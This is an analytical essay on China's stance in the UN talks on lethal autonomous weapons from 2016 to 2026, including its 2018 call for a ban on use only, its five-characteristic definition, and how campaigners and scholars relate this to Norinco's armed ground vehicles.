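# Norinco's autonomous ground weapons and China's position in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

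## The UN talks, Norinco, and what China said in April 2018

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is the United Nations' term for weapons that can select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Campaigners call them killer robots. States have discussed them at the UN since 2013 but have never agreed on a stricter definition. In April 2018, China's delegation in Geneva asked for a treaty against the use of fully autonomous weapons, then told campaigners that its proposal did not cover developing or producing them. Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, builds and exhibits armed ground vehicles with growing autonomy. Whether these vehicles conflict with the proposal depends largely on exactly what China said in 2018, and there is less evidence for that than its frequent repetition suggests.

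### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1981. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, call it an umbrella treaty, a general text to which states attach protocols that each ban or restrict one kind of weapon. The original three protocols dealt with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, with landmines and booby traps, and with incendiary weapons. States later added one on blinding lasers and one on explosive remnants of war. A government that wants new law on autonomous weapons can therefore ask for a sixth protocol, as China did in 2018. The convention had 125 parties at the end of 2018. China is a party to it and to all five protocols, as its *Working paper* (2025) notes.

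The treaty's existing protocol on undetectable fragments prohibits only use, and its protocol on blinding lasers prohibits use and transfer. Neither forbids states from developing or manufacturing the weapons, so a protocol confined to use would have a precedent in this treaty.

Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began under the CCW in 2014. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is in practice a conference of government delegations, open to any interested state, UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups. It does not write law but reports to the parties, who may then decide to negotiate.

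Both the group and the parties decide by consensus. The group's instructions, reprinted in the *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), require it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". In effect, any state can veto an agreement that most of the others want, as Human Rights Watch, a New York-based campaigning organisation, complained in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020). A paper published by VCDNP (2018), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, contrasts this with the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and notes that the difference clearly mattered to the states that chose the CCW as the forum. A state can obstruct even small matters. When the parties renewed the group's mandate for 2019, Russia insisted on seven days of meetings instead of ten, and got them.

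States frustrated with the CCW can negotiate a treaty outside it, as a group of governments did for anti-personnel mines after the CCW's amended landmine protocol stopped short of a ban. Inside the CCW, any state could veto a protocol, so China could not obtain one over American or Russian objections, but it could block one whose wording it disliked.

The group is still the main forum. Delegations spent its March 2026 session on a draft text for a possible instrument (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). In September 2026 they agreed by consensus on a set of elements but did not settle whether these should become binding law.

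Much of the argument in Geneva is about the human operator's role, which is often described as *in the loop* or *on the loop*. A human in the loop must approve each attack before the weapon fires. A human on the loop supervises a weapon that can fire by itself, and may step in to stop it. The main difference is that an on-the-loop weapon will fire if the operator does nothing. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) includes two examples that delegates considered that April. One is a defensive system against incoming rockets, artillery and mortar shells, which is close to the on-the-loop model. It needs a high level of automation to react in time, but an operator watches and can intervene. The other is a proposed underwater vessel that would compare sonar readings with a register of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes when it recognised a civilian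 one. As described, it needs no operator at the moment of firing.

Delegates could not agree on which weapons they were discussing. Some thought the weapons did not yet exist, while others thought they were already in service. China's delegation had observed in 2017 that some people in the room were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys, a remark that gave Pytlak (2018), *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*, its title. This disagreement matters because a state can support a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and mean something much rarer than its listeners do.

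### Norinco and the state that owns it

Two companies share the name Norinco. The parent, China North Industries Group Corporation Limited, does business as Norinco Group abroad and as China Ordnance Industries Group at home. It is among the world's largest arms companies, with revenue of 82.6 billion US dollars in 2023 and about 216,000 employees. Its subsidiary, China North Industries Corporation, was founded in 1980, is called simply "Norinco", and markets the group's products internationally. A brochure or exhibition stand may therefore carry the subsidiary's name even if a factory elsewhere in the group built the machine.

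The group makes firearms, artillery, ammunition, missiles, combat vehicles, drones, radars and remote-controlled weapon stations, which are powered gun mounts that an operator can aim and fire from a distance. It also has non-military interests in oil, minerals, civilian explosives and engineering contracts. Its foreign customers include Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela.

The Chinese state owns Norinco's parent company through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, an agency under the State Council, China's cabinet. The Foreign Ministry, which also answers to the State Council, represents China in the Geneva negotiations through its arms control department and its disarmament ambassador. The armed forces, not these two bodies, order weapons for the army. Their Equipment Development Department reports to the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist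 Party commands the People's Liberation Army. In April 2018 Xi Jinping headed the Party, the state and the commission.

Norinco and China's UN delegation answer to the same leadership through different channels, and the diplomats have no authority over what the army buys. Within days of the April session, Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the Chinese military, warned in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) that there might be "daylight" between China's diplomacy on autonomous weapons and its military's approach to them.

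The scope of a ban matters to Norinco because the company designs, builds and sells weapons but does not use them. A protocol that banned only use would bind armies and leave all of Norinco's own work lawful. It could still reduce the company's sales, since an army that may not use a weapon has little reason to buy one, but that effect would depend on which customers joined the protocol and how it defined the weapon.

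### The session of 9 to 13 April 2018

The fullest account of the session comes from Mary Wareham, who worked for Human Rights Watch and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a global coalition of non-governmental organisations. In *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018), a briefing note for delegates in Geneva, the coalition called on states to ban "the development, production, and use" of fully autonomous weapons.

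*Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) records 84 states at the group's second meeting. After a general exchange of views on Monday, delegates spent most of the week on the characteristics of the weapons and the relation between humans and machines. They left the question of what to do, including whether to write new law, until Friday 13 April.

In a position paper dated 11 April, China reserved the term LAWS for weapons with five characteristics, one of which was that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Kania points out that China had supported a binding protocol in a December 2016 paper but did not repeat that support in the new one. Yet that Friday the delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". China was the first permanent member of the Security Council to back a ban, and Boulanin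 and colleagues report that none of the other four had joined it by the end of 2018.

Colombia and Djibouti called for a ban on the same day, and Austria had done so on the Monday. These three countries and China brought the campaign's list of supporting countries from 22 to 26. Most of the states that spoke during the week accepted that humans must keep some control over weapons, but France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law. The session ended without a formal decision.

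The campaign was generous in counting China as a supporter, since China had endorsed only one of the three parts of the campaign's demand. The campaign's May 2018 country list kept China among the 26, but with an asterisk and a note that the Chinese call covered the use of fully autonomous weapons and "not their development or production".

### The evidence for the use-only limit

China's call for a ban on *use* is well documented. The words Kania quotes contain that limit, and so does the speech Wareham gave to the meeting later the same day for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The speech welcomed China's wish for a protocol "to prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons" and added that China, in reply to the campaign's queries, had "confirmed that its ban call is limited to use only". On the evidence from the time, China asked for a ban on use in the morning and, when campaigners asked,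 confirmed the same day that it meant only that. Two years later, Human Rights Watch wrote that China had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and "later clarified" that it meant use alone, wording that makes the episode sound like a retreat.

The explicit exclusion of development and production comes only from the delegation's answer to campaigners. Wareham wrote in June 2018 that the delegation "supports banning use of fully autonomous weapons, but not development or production". This is a paraphrase that does not name the diplomat who answered, and neither the question nor the exact reply is on record. The exact wording could matter, because the paraphrase would fit a delegation defending a right to develop these weapons or one only describing how far its proposal goes.

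Besides her own memory, Wareham's report drew on notes by Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and two Harvard law students, notes by Allison Pytlak of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and statements that the UN and Pytlak's organisation had posted online. All the note-takers were on the campaign's side. Two days after the week ended, Pytlak (2018) published an editorial on it, *Choices*, in which she argued for a prohibition and did not mention China.

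Later accounts add less evidence than their number suggests. Kania credits the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for the claim that China's proposal was limited to use, and the campaign repeated the claim before the next session in *UN seeks to retain human control over force* (2018). Human Rights Watch and Boulanin and colleagues both state that the proposal left out development and production, citing China's position paper. But that paper is dated 11 April, two days before the delegation's statement, and by Kania's account it contained no call for a protocol. It is good evidence for what China meant by LAWS, but not for what the delegation said on the Friday or how it answered the campaign.

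The official papers do not show which views were China's. The chair's summary of 13 April records that some delegations wanted new binding provisions, possibly as a CCW protocol, and that others thought existing law sufficient, but it does not name the states that held these views. The group's report of October 2018 also sets out the options without naming states. A list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) does show that China spoke twice that Friday. It spoke third, after Argentina and Germany, which fits Wareham's recollection that she had heard the call "this morning". It spoke again late in the debate, shortly before Wareham.

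Even so, Wareham's account is probably right. She reported China's answer to the delegations within hours, in a forum where a misquoted government could make trouble for her. The answer was also unwelcome to her campaign, which wanted all three activities banned and would have preferred to announce China as a full supporter. China was not listed to speak again after her speech, so its silence that afternoon means little. But its delegation was back in Geneva in August, after the campaign had published the limit more than once, and none of these accounts records a Chinese objection.

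An official recording could improve on this. The UN keeps audio of CCW meetings, and Wareham's report directs readers to it. Human Rights Watch cites such recordings for what Egypt and Bulgaria said earlier that week, and written texts for Colombia's and Djibouti's speeches on Friday 13 April, but it cites neither for China's. If the audio from that Friday survives, it would establish the exact wording of China's call and show what the delegation said in its second turn. It would settle the point about development and production only if China made that point from the floor. If a diplomat gave the answer outside the meeting, the campaigners' notes may be the only record.

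## China's position in its own terms

The only record of China's answer to campaigners in April 2018 comes from the campaigners, but China also set out its position in papers and statements between 2016 and 2025. By 2022 these amounted to a full proposal that states should first agree on a definition of the weapons, then ban the worst of them by treaty and leave each country to regulate the rest. Much of this is easier to defend than the 2018 episode suggests, though China's support for a treaty has become more openly conditional.

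### The 2016 paper and the model of blinding lasers

In December 2016, sixteen months before that exchange, China argued that existing law left a gap. In its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China accepted that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, should in principle apply to LAWS. But it doubted that the weapons could comply, because a machine might fail to tell soldiers from civilians and could not judge whether an attack would do civilians disproportionate harm. It would also be hard to establish who was responsible for an unlawful attack. China thought the legal reviews that some states conduct of their new weapons could not solve the problem, because the reviews differ from state to state and bind nobody.

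In its 2016 paper, China therefore supported a "legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS", similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. The delegation was restating this position when it told campaigners in 2018 that its proposal covered use only. China also saw a danger in development, warning in the same paper that developing and using LAWS would make war cheaper and more frequent. Yet the only interim step it asked of states was caution in using the weapons, especially around civilians.

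The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is limited in the same way, since it has no clause on development. Under Article 1, states may not "employ" lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transfer them to any state or non-state entity. China therefore did not invent the idea of a ban on use to protect its own arms industry, though campaigners may think such a ban too weak.

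A protocol on autonomous weapons that copied the laser protocol's clause on transfers would stop China from exporting the banned weapons, which makes the precedent less convenient for Norinco. China cited the laser protocol again in 2022 and 2024 without mentioning the clause, so it is unclear whether China wants a similar one for autonomous weapons.

The laser protocol also leaves most military lasers lawful. Article 2 requires armies to take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with the lasers they use. China later proposed a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons, with a ban on a narrow class and precautions for the rest.

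### The five characteristics

In its position paper of 11 April 2018, China listed five characteristics of LAWS. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, quoted the list from the paper, and China repeated it almost word for word in 2022.

1. Lethality means that the system carries enough explosive charge, or other means, to kill. An unarmed scout vehicle falls outside the definition however independently it drives.
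2. Autonomy means the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". The word "entire" does much of the work here. If a person has to approve the shot, the weapon is not autonomous in this sense, even if it found the target by itself.
3. Impossibility of termination means that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon with a human on the loop therefore falls outside the definition, provided that the operator's stop command works.
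4. Indiscriminate effect means that the weapon will kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution means that the weapon learns from its surroundings without help and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected.

In 2016 China treated the weapons' inability to distinguish soldiers from civilians as a reason to regulate them, but in 2018 the fourth characteristic made indiscriminate killing part of its definition of LAWS. China's 2016 concerns about proportionality and accountability would still apply to a machine that attacks only radar stations and fires without human approval. But it would not count as LAWS under the 2018 definition, because its attacks are not indiscriminate.

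China has a reasonable motive for defining the weapons this way. The CCW works by consensus, and few governments would want to defend a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately. A ban on such weapons has a better chance of adoption than one that covers systems already in service. Critics object that such a ban would prohibit very little.

### What China would ban and what it would regulate

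The 2018 list left open what should happen to weapons with only some of the five characteristics. China came closer to an answer in August 2022, when its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, submitted to the GGE, proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" systems and regulate "acceptable" ones.

Commentators often say that China would ban only weapons with all five characteristics, and the wording of its 2022 proposal supports this reading. China wrote that systems "with all of the five characteristics" carried significant humanitarian risks, and that states could work towards a legal instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems".

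China complicated this reading by writing that the basic characteristics of unacceptable systems should include, but not be limited to, these five. It may have meant that states could add a sixth requirement, which would narrow the ban further, or that a weapon could be unacceptable for some other reason, which would make the unacceptable category wider than the proposed ban. China also invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it evidently did not regard the list as finished.

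China describes an acceptable system as one that may be highly autonomous but always stays under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the basic rules of humanitarian law: distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm and taking precautions.

The 2022 paper's descriptions of banned and acceptable systems do not cover every weapon. For example, a torpedo might select its own targets and be impossible to recall after launch, but attack only warships and never alter its own programming. The ban would not apply to it, because it neither kills indiscriminately nor learns. It would not count as acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it.

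China wanted "tiered and categorized" regulation for acceptable systems, meaning different rules for different kinds and degrees of autonomy. Each country would choose its own measures according to its national situation. China also asked states to restrain their own research and development, keep people involved throughout a weapon's life, and train those who develop or use it. International ethical norms could come first. None of this would bind a state that chose weak measures, so the treaty would have legal force only for unacceptable systems.

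The 2022 wording also makes it unclear whether China still wants to ban only the use of these weapons. China wrote of an instrument to prohibit the weapons themselves, not just their use. It used similar language in a May 2024 submission, printed in the UN's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's collection of governments' views. That wording could include development, but both times China named the laser protocol as the example to follow, and that protocol covers only use and transfer. Cuba's submission to the same collection went further and explicitly asked for a ban on manufacture, possession and use. China has probably not moved far from its 2016 position, but it no longer states the limit as plainly.

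### Why China resists a wider ban

China's main technical argument is that software can take over some steps in the "killing chain" without making a weapon indiscriminate. The killing chain is China's term for the sequence from observing a target to deciding on an attack and carrying it out. China gave the example of a reconnaissance drone, which may be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns because its autonomy plays no part in killing. China wanted the GGE to separate remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people, all differences that a ban on autonomy as such would ignore.

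Other governments share part of this concern. The United Nations collection records several states' view that certain automatic anti-aircraft and missile defences should not count as LAWS, because armies have used them for decades without legal controversy. A state that relies on such defences has good reason to check the wording of any ban before agreeing to negotiate.

China also points out that the technology has civilian uses. In 2022 it warned that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and "even their rights to use relevant technologies peacefully", and it repeated the warning in 2024. China's concern is that arms control could hold back artificial intelligence more generally. The overlap between civilian and military uses is also the best argument for leaving development out of a ban, although China does not spell it out. Software that steers a driverless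 lorry or recognises pedestrians can also steer an armed vehicle or recognise soldiers. Inspectors enforcing a ban on development would have to judge what code was for, whereas a ban on use concerns what an army does in war.

This argument has a limit, because a ban on development need not outlaw civilian research. Lasers have civilian uses too, so in the laser protocol states prohibited only those "specifically designed" to blind. A development ban could use the same phrase and apply only to complete weapons, not to navigation and recognition software, though it would still be hard to verify.

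The oldest part of China's position is its demand that definitions come first. In 2016 China called the definition and scope of LAWS "the precondition" for discussing anything else about them. It asked for a strict account of the human role, and dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague to replace one. Earlier discussion in Geneva had shown that the problem is real, since states cannot know what they are giving up until they know which weapons a ban would cover. In 2024 China added that "lethal" had to stay in the definition, or the talks would widen from LAWS to autonomous weapons in general and stall.

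Several states told the United Nations that negotiations could begin without an exact definition, and some thought negotiators could agree on one while drafting the prohibitions. The laser protocol gives them some support, since Article 1 identifies the banned weapon within the prohibition itself. It is still fair for China to ask that a treaty include a definition, but requiring one before talks start is more troubling, because the forum works by consensus and any state can delay negotiations indefinitely by refusing to agree on a definition.

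China wants the talks to stay within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In its 2024 submission, it defended the consensus rule and warned that a "hasty attempt to start over again" elsewhere could widen the differences between countries. China has a practical case, since a treaty that the main military powers refuse to join would not restrain them. The rule also serves China's interests by giving it a veto.

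China's offer, though narrow, went further than the position of the United States and Russia, which wanted no new law at all in 2018. A Chinese official could fairly ask why China should give up developing weapons that its two strongest military competitors would not even agree to stop using. That is a good reason for China not to give up development unilaterally, but it does not explain why China would exclude development from a treaty that bound all three countries.

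### From 2019 to the 2026 Review Conference

China called again for a binding instrument in October 2019. At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a paper on military uses of artificial intelligence in general. According to South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li urged countries, "especially great powers", to exercise restraint in developing AI weapons, and said China opposed using the technology to seek absolute military superiority. China is therefore willing to discuss development, but it asks only for restraint, which each government can interpret for itself. It calls for a ban only on a much smaller class of weapons.

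More recently, China has attached a condition to its support for a treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024), delivered to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (the First Committee), said that states needed to negotiate a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". The ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) used a similar phrase, "when the conditions are mature", but was more specific. It said that states first had to reach consensus on "working characterisations", meaning a provisional description of the weapons, and on the scope of the rules.

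This partly restates China's 2016 demand for definitions. In 2016, however, China supported a protocol without specifying a time. It now supports negotiations at some later point, but has not said how to determine when that point has arrived. China's working paper for the November 2025 CCW meeting backed further discussion in the GGE and did not mention a binding instrument. That omission is weak evidence of a retreat, because the paper covered the whole convention and gave much of its space to mine clearance.

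China has been cautious in UN votes too. In autumn 2023 the First Committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution asking the Secretary-General to gather governments' views on LAWS. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists China among eight abstainers, with Israel, Iran and Saudi Arabia, while Russia and India voted against. China probably abstained because it objects to other forums, and the resolution brought the subject before the General Assembly.

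The committee voted again on 6 November 2025, on a draft known as L.41. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the draft called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", but did not itself open negotiations. It passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

China was probably one of the eight, but the evidence is inconsistent. The UN library's catalogue entry for UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the resolution that the full Assembly adopted on 1 December, lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. Russia is an unlikely sponsor because it voted against the 2023 text. The entry also lists Colombia, Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela as additional sponsors, although all five were already on the campaign's list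 of co-sponsors in November. A cataloguing mistake seems more likely than a change in China's position.

Another General Assembly resolution, in October 2026, called for negotiations and won 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), a comparison of press coverage, reports these figures but does not give China's vote.

By then the GGE had made some progress on the first of China's conditions. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining LAWS, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Geo News. If China accepts that text as the working characterisation it asked for, it can no longer give the lack of one as a reason to wait, though it could still argue that states disagree about the scope of the rules.

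The Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, then had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that can kill without human control. The conference's Swiss chair suggested a two-year mandate for a binding protocol. According to Semblen's summary of the coverage, the United States wanted five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and joined Russia and Israel in opposing negotiations on binding rules. After talks that ran through the last night, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 without committing to make it binding, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

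China's part in this is harder to establish. Activists quoted by the Associated Press blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. According to Semblen's summary, two European diplomats accused the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel of resisting binding rules. China's absence from that list could mean that it supported a treaty, or only that it let others object. Since the conference decided by consensus, China must at least have accepted the result. The result suits it well because the talks stay in the CCW, where it keeps its veto, and it does not have to say until 2028 whether the conditions for a binding treaty are mature.

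## How campaigners and scholars use the gap

By the time of the 2026 conference, critics had spent eight years contrasting China's call for a ban with the weapons its industry was building. Campaigners mostly draw this contrast to argue for a wider treaty, while scholars ask whether China's offer is sincere. Some campaign reports and news articles name Norinco, but the most developed criticism is about China in general. Even the campaigners who name Norinco do not claim that its vehicles would break the ban China proposed.

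### Who names Norinco

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (March 2020) still lists China among 30 countries that want a prohibition, with the same asterisk beside its name as in 2018. It also lists eight opponents of a treaty, including the other four permanent members of the Security Council, but mentions no manufacturer.

Human Rights Watch was harsher, and in 2020 called the use-only limit "unsurprising" because China was among the countries most advanced in pursuing such weapons. This guess about motive explains why China would limit its proposal, but not why it made one, since an advanced weapons programme gives a government a reason to oppose any treaty, as the United States and Russia did. Human Rights Watch added that China had not explicitly repeated its call since April 2018, which is hard to reconcile with China's October 2019 statement in favour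 of a binding instrument. The report's summary and its entry on China criticise the state and do not mention Norinco.

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the campaign, does name Norinco. In a box on China's UN position in *State of AI* (April 2019), PAX writes that the distinction between use and development had raised questions about what China really wanted. Two pages later, it describes Norinco as "leading the way" in increasingly autonomous ground vehicles, with the Cavalry as its one example. PAX does not connect the two passages itself. Its only evidence about the Cavalry's autonomy is a Norinco spokesman's remark that limited machine vision and "intelligent behaviour" had made autonomous ground vehicles hard to field, which is odd evidence for a lead.

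Later that year, for *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), PAX selected 50 arms companies and asked each whether it was developing lethal autonomous weapons and whether it had a policy on them. Norinco's entry lists four ground vehicles, the Cavalry, War Wolf, Sharp Claw and King Leopard, but no policy or statement.

PAX probably rated Norinco "high concern". Slijper gave that rating to companies that worked on relevant technology and did not respond in a meaningful way. Companies that did not respond but had no known work of this kind got "medium concern". At least 12 of the 16 companies rated medium had not answered the questions, since only eight companies answered and four of those got the best rating. Norinco's vehicles make a "high concern" rating more likely, but the Chinese examples of that rating in Slijper's summary are two aerospace groups, AVIC and CASC, not Norinco.

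The missing policy is weak evidence about Norinco's intentions. Slijper found Chinese companies very difficult, if not impossible, to contact by email, so Norinco may never have seen the questions. Only one American company replied, and Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon all received the high-concern rating. Slijper also declined to judge how autonomous any product was, because companies keep technical details secret and use the word "autonomous" loosely in advertising. He described the Cavalry as having high levels of autonomy "but with a human operator in charge". If so, it would not meet his definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which attacks without meaningful human control.

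The campaign's next set of examples did not include Norinco. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021) described ten systems, two of them Chinese: the JARI, an armed unmanned boat from a shipbuilding company, and the Blowfish, a small armed helicopter made by Ziyan. The ten also included one ground vehicle from Russia and one from the United States. But Kayser noted that such vehicles still needed a person to steer them remotely, which made them less useful examples of autonomy than loitering munitions, small flying bombs that can search an area for a target.

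Some journalists have linked Norinco more closely to China's diplomacy. TechNode (2019), a news site covering Chinese technology, described China's stance on a ban as ambiguous and then quoted Zeng Yi, a senior Norinco executive. Zeng had told a Beijing security forum in 2018 that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields, and he expected autonomous weapons to be everywhere in war by 2025. The quotation shows that a Norinco executive welcomed the technology, but Zeng was forecasting how wars would be fought, not describing a Norinco product, and he did not speak for the Foreign Ministry.

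More recent coverage has shifted to artificial intelligence in general. A Reuters investigation printed in the Taipei Times (2025) opened with Norinco's P60, a vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can perform combat-support operations by itself. According to Reuters, Communist Party officials promoted it as an early showcase of how China is using artificial intelligence to catch up with the United States militarily. Combat support can mean carrying supplies, so the example is little evidence of who decides to fire.

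### Is the ambiguity deliberate?

Elsa Kania made the best-known scholarly version of the charge four days after China's announcement. She pointed out that on the same day China called for a ban, its air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms and explore new ideas for fighting with them. She concluded that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building autonomous weapons.

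That conclusion is sound, but the contest does not show that China broke its word. China had just told campaigners that its proposal did not cover development, which includes a contest like this one. A swarm can also fly and coordinate autonomously while a person chooses its targets, and Kania does not say whether the air force meant this kind of swarm or one that chooses its own. The shared date is probably a coincidence, because the air force and the diplomats report to the leadership through separate channels.

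She makes a stronger point by comparing definitions. In 2011, the Chinese military's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses artificial intelligence to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The definition does not require that the weapon be impossible to stop or that it kill indiscriminately. The military therefore already had a term for the wider class of weapons that worries campaigners when the diplomats proposed banning a much rarer kind. The entry makes it hard to argue that China lacked a broader concept, though it does not commit the government to banning everything it describes.

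Kania explains the difference partly through "legal warfare", a Chinese military doctrine of using law to discredit and restrain an opponent while avoiding restraint oneself. On this reading, China backs a ban because the public in the United States and other democracies cares about killer robots and may press its own government to give them up. China gives up little in return, since its definition does not cover its own programmes. Kania raised this as a possibility in 2018, then wrote more firmly in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) that legal warfare characterised China's approach to international law.

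Kania relies on a general doctrine and a comparison with cyber warfare, where China denounced American dominance while building offensive forces. She has no testimony from inside the delegation. The theory is also hard to test, since a sincere but cautious China might have made the same offer, and most governments prefer treaties that burden their rivals more than themselves.

But Kania herself doubted in 2018 that Chinese commanders would release fully autonomous machines on a battlefield, because they prize centralised control and hesitate to trust even junior officers with much freedom. In 2020 she found no clear evidence that China's military was keener than other militaries to remove people from decisions, and no direct evidence that it had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an AI weapon. The companies she discusses make drones, missiles and ships, and do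 not include Norinco.

Kania also advised the US government to keep pointing out inconsistencies between what China says and what it does. American officials were already doing this. In November 2019, a month after China had again called for a binding instrument, Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned that Chinese companies were selling drones in the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". Kania thought he probably meant a product made by Ziyan. According to Kayser, Ziyan's Blowfish attacks only after an operator approves, so the advertising may have been exaggerated.

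In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) agree that China supports a ban while promoting a narrow understanding of the weapons, but they attribute this to competition inside China. People working in the economy, science, defence and diplomacy have different habits and interests, and they pull the country's position in different directions. A vague position may therefore be a compromise rather than a deliberate attempt to deceive foreigners.

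The Chinese delegates whom Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed did not think their definition was narrow. They expected rapid technological progress to produce weapons without any human oversight soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. Their interviews are useful evidence of how they explain their proposal, though diplomats have good reason to defend their own text. Their answer also covers only part of the definition. Better technology might well produce a weapon that nobody supervises, but it would not give an army a reason to want one that kills regardless of its target.

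*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps the domestic debate using official, military and academic sources, and gives some support to both accounts. It finds that China uses ambiguity strategically, to balance international cooperation against national security. It also finds real argument about ethics, and a principle that humans led by the Communist Party must keep control. These findings are compatible with Qiao-Franco and Bode's, because a leadership can inherit a vague compromise and then find it useful. Kania is probably right that the ambiguity benefits China, but she has not shown that China created it for that purpose.

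### The narrow test and the secret reviews

Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, focuses more on what China's definition would permit than on China's motive. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, he reads the definition as covering only weapons that have all five characteristics. On this reading, a weapon that lacks any one of them may be highly autonomous as long as people have some "appropriate" involvement. Mako thinks this is more consistent with keeping a human on the loop than with requiring a person to approve every attack.

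He worries mainly that such a weapon could still break the law of war, even though its operator could switch it off. It might fail to tell civilians from soldiers in a crowded street. It would also be harder to determine which commander was to blame, because the machine would have made much of the decision.

China can answer that its 2022 proposal would still hold these weapons to humanitarian law. Mako knows this, but he does not trust national governments to enforce that law on themselves. He makes China sound stricter than it is by saying it has demanded "meaningful human control", a phrase that China dismissed in 2016 as too vague. He also reports that China abstained on the General Assembly committee's draft in November 2025, which supports the more likely reading of the conflicting UN record.

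Much then depends on each country's own weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. China is a party, but Mako complains that it reveals very little about its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese lawyers have examined any particular vehicle or what they concluded.

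Mako concedes that China's secrecy is "not unlike that of other major powers". In 2016, China dismissed national reviews as a solution, but its 2022 plan leaves most autonomous weapons to national measures. The earlier position makes the plan harder to defend, because other governments have little reason to trust China's reviews if China does not trust theirs.

### Would a ban on use alone work?

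The practical case against a use-only ban is that an army could prepare to break it by designing the weapon, building it in quantity, training with it and storing it. If a war went badly, the army could field the weapon at short notice, and the treaty would depend on the government's restraint just when restraint was hardest. Rivals who foresaw this would build their own. Kayser told TechNode that states seem to be exploring such weapons mainly because their adversaries are doing the same, and a use-only ban would leave that reason in place. PAX's *The State of AI*, a web summary of the group's April 2019 report, therefore has good grounds to call for a ban on development and production as well as deployment.

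The history of chemical weapons supports both sides. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war, but not their manufacture. Many parties kept stocks and reserved the right to retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined the protocol. But Germany and the Western Allies did not use their large stocks against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. The ban on use was a first step, but states did not ban the development and production of biological weapons until 1972, 47 years after the protocol, or of chemical weapons until 1993, 68 years after it.

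A wider ban on autonomous weapons might not delay their use as long as campaigners hope. Slijper argues that a drone that identifies targets without a human decision is only a small step from one that also destroys them, and that existing technology could make this possible. Kania likewise notes that China could modify some remotely controlled drones to operate with more autonomy. If so, a state could obey a full ban while keeping a fleet of remote-controlled machines, then convert them with new software when war came.

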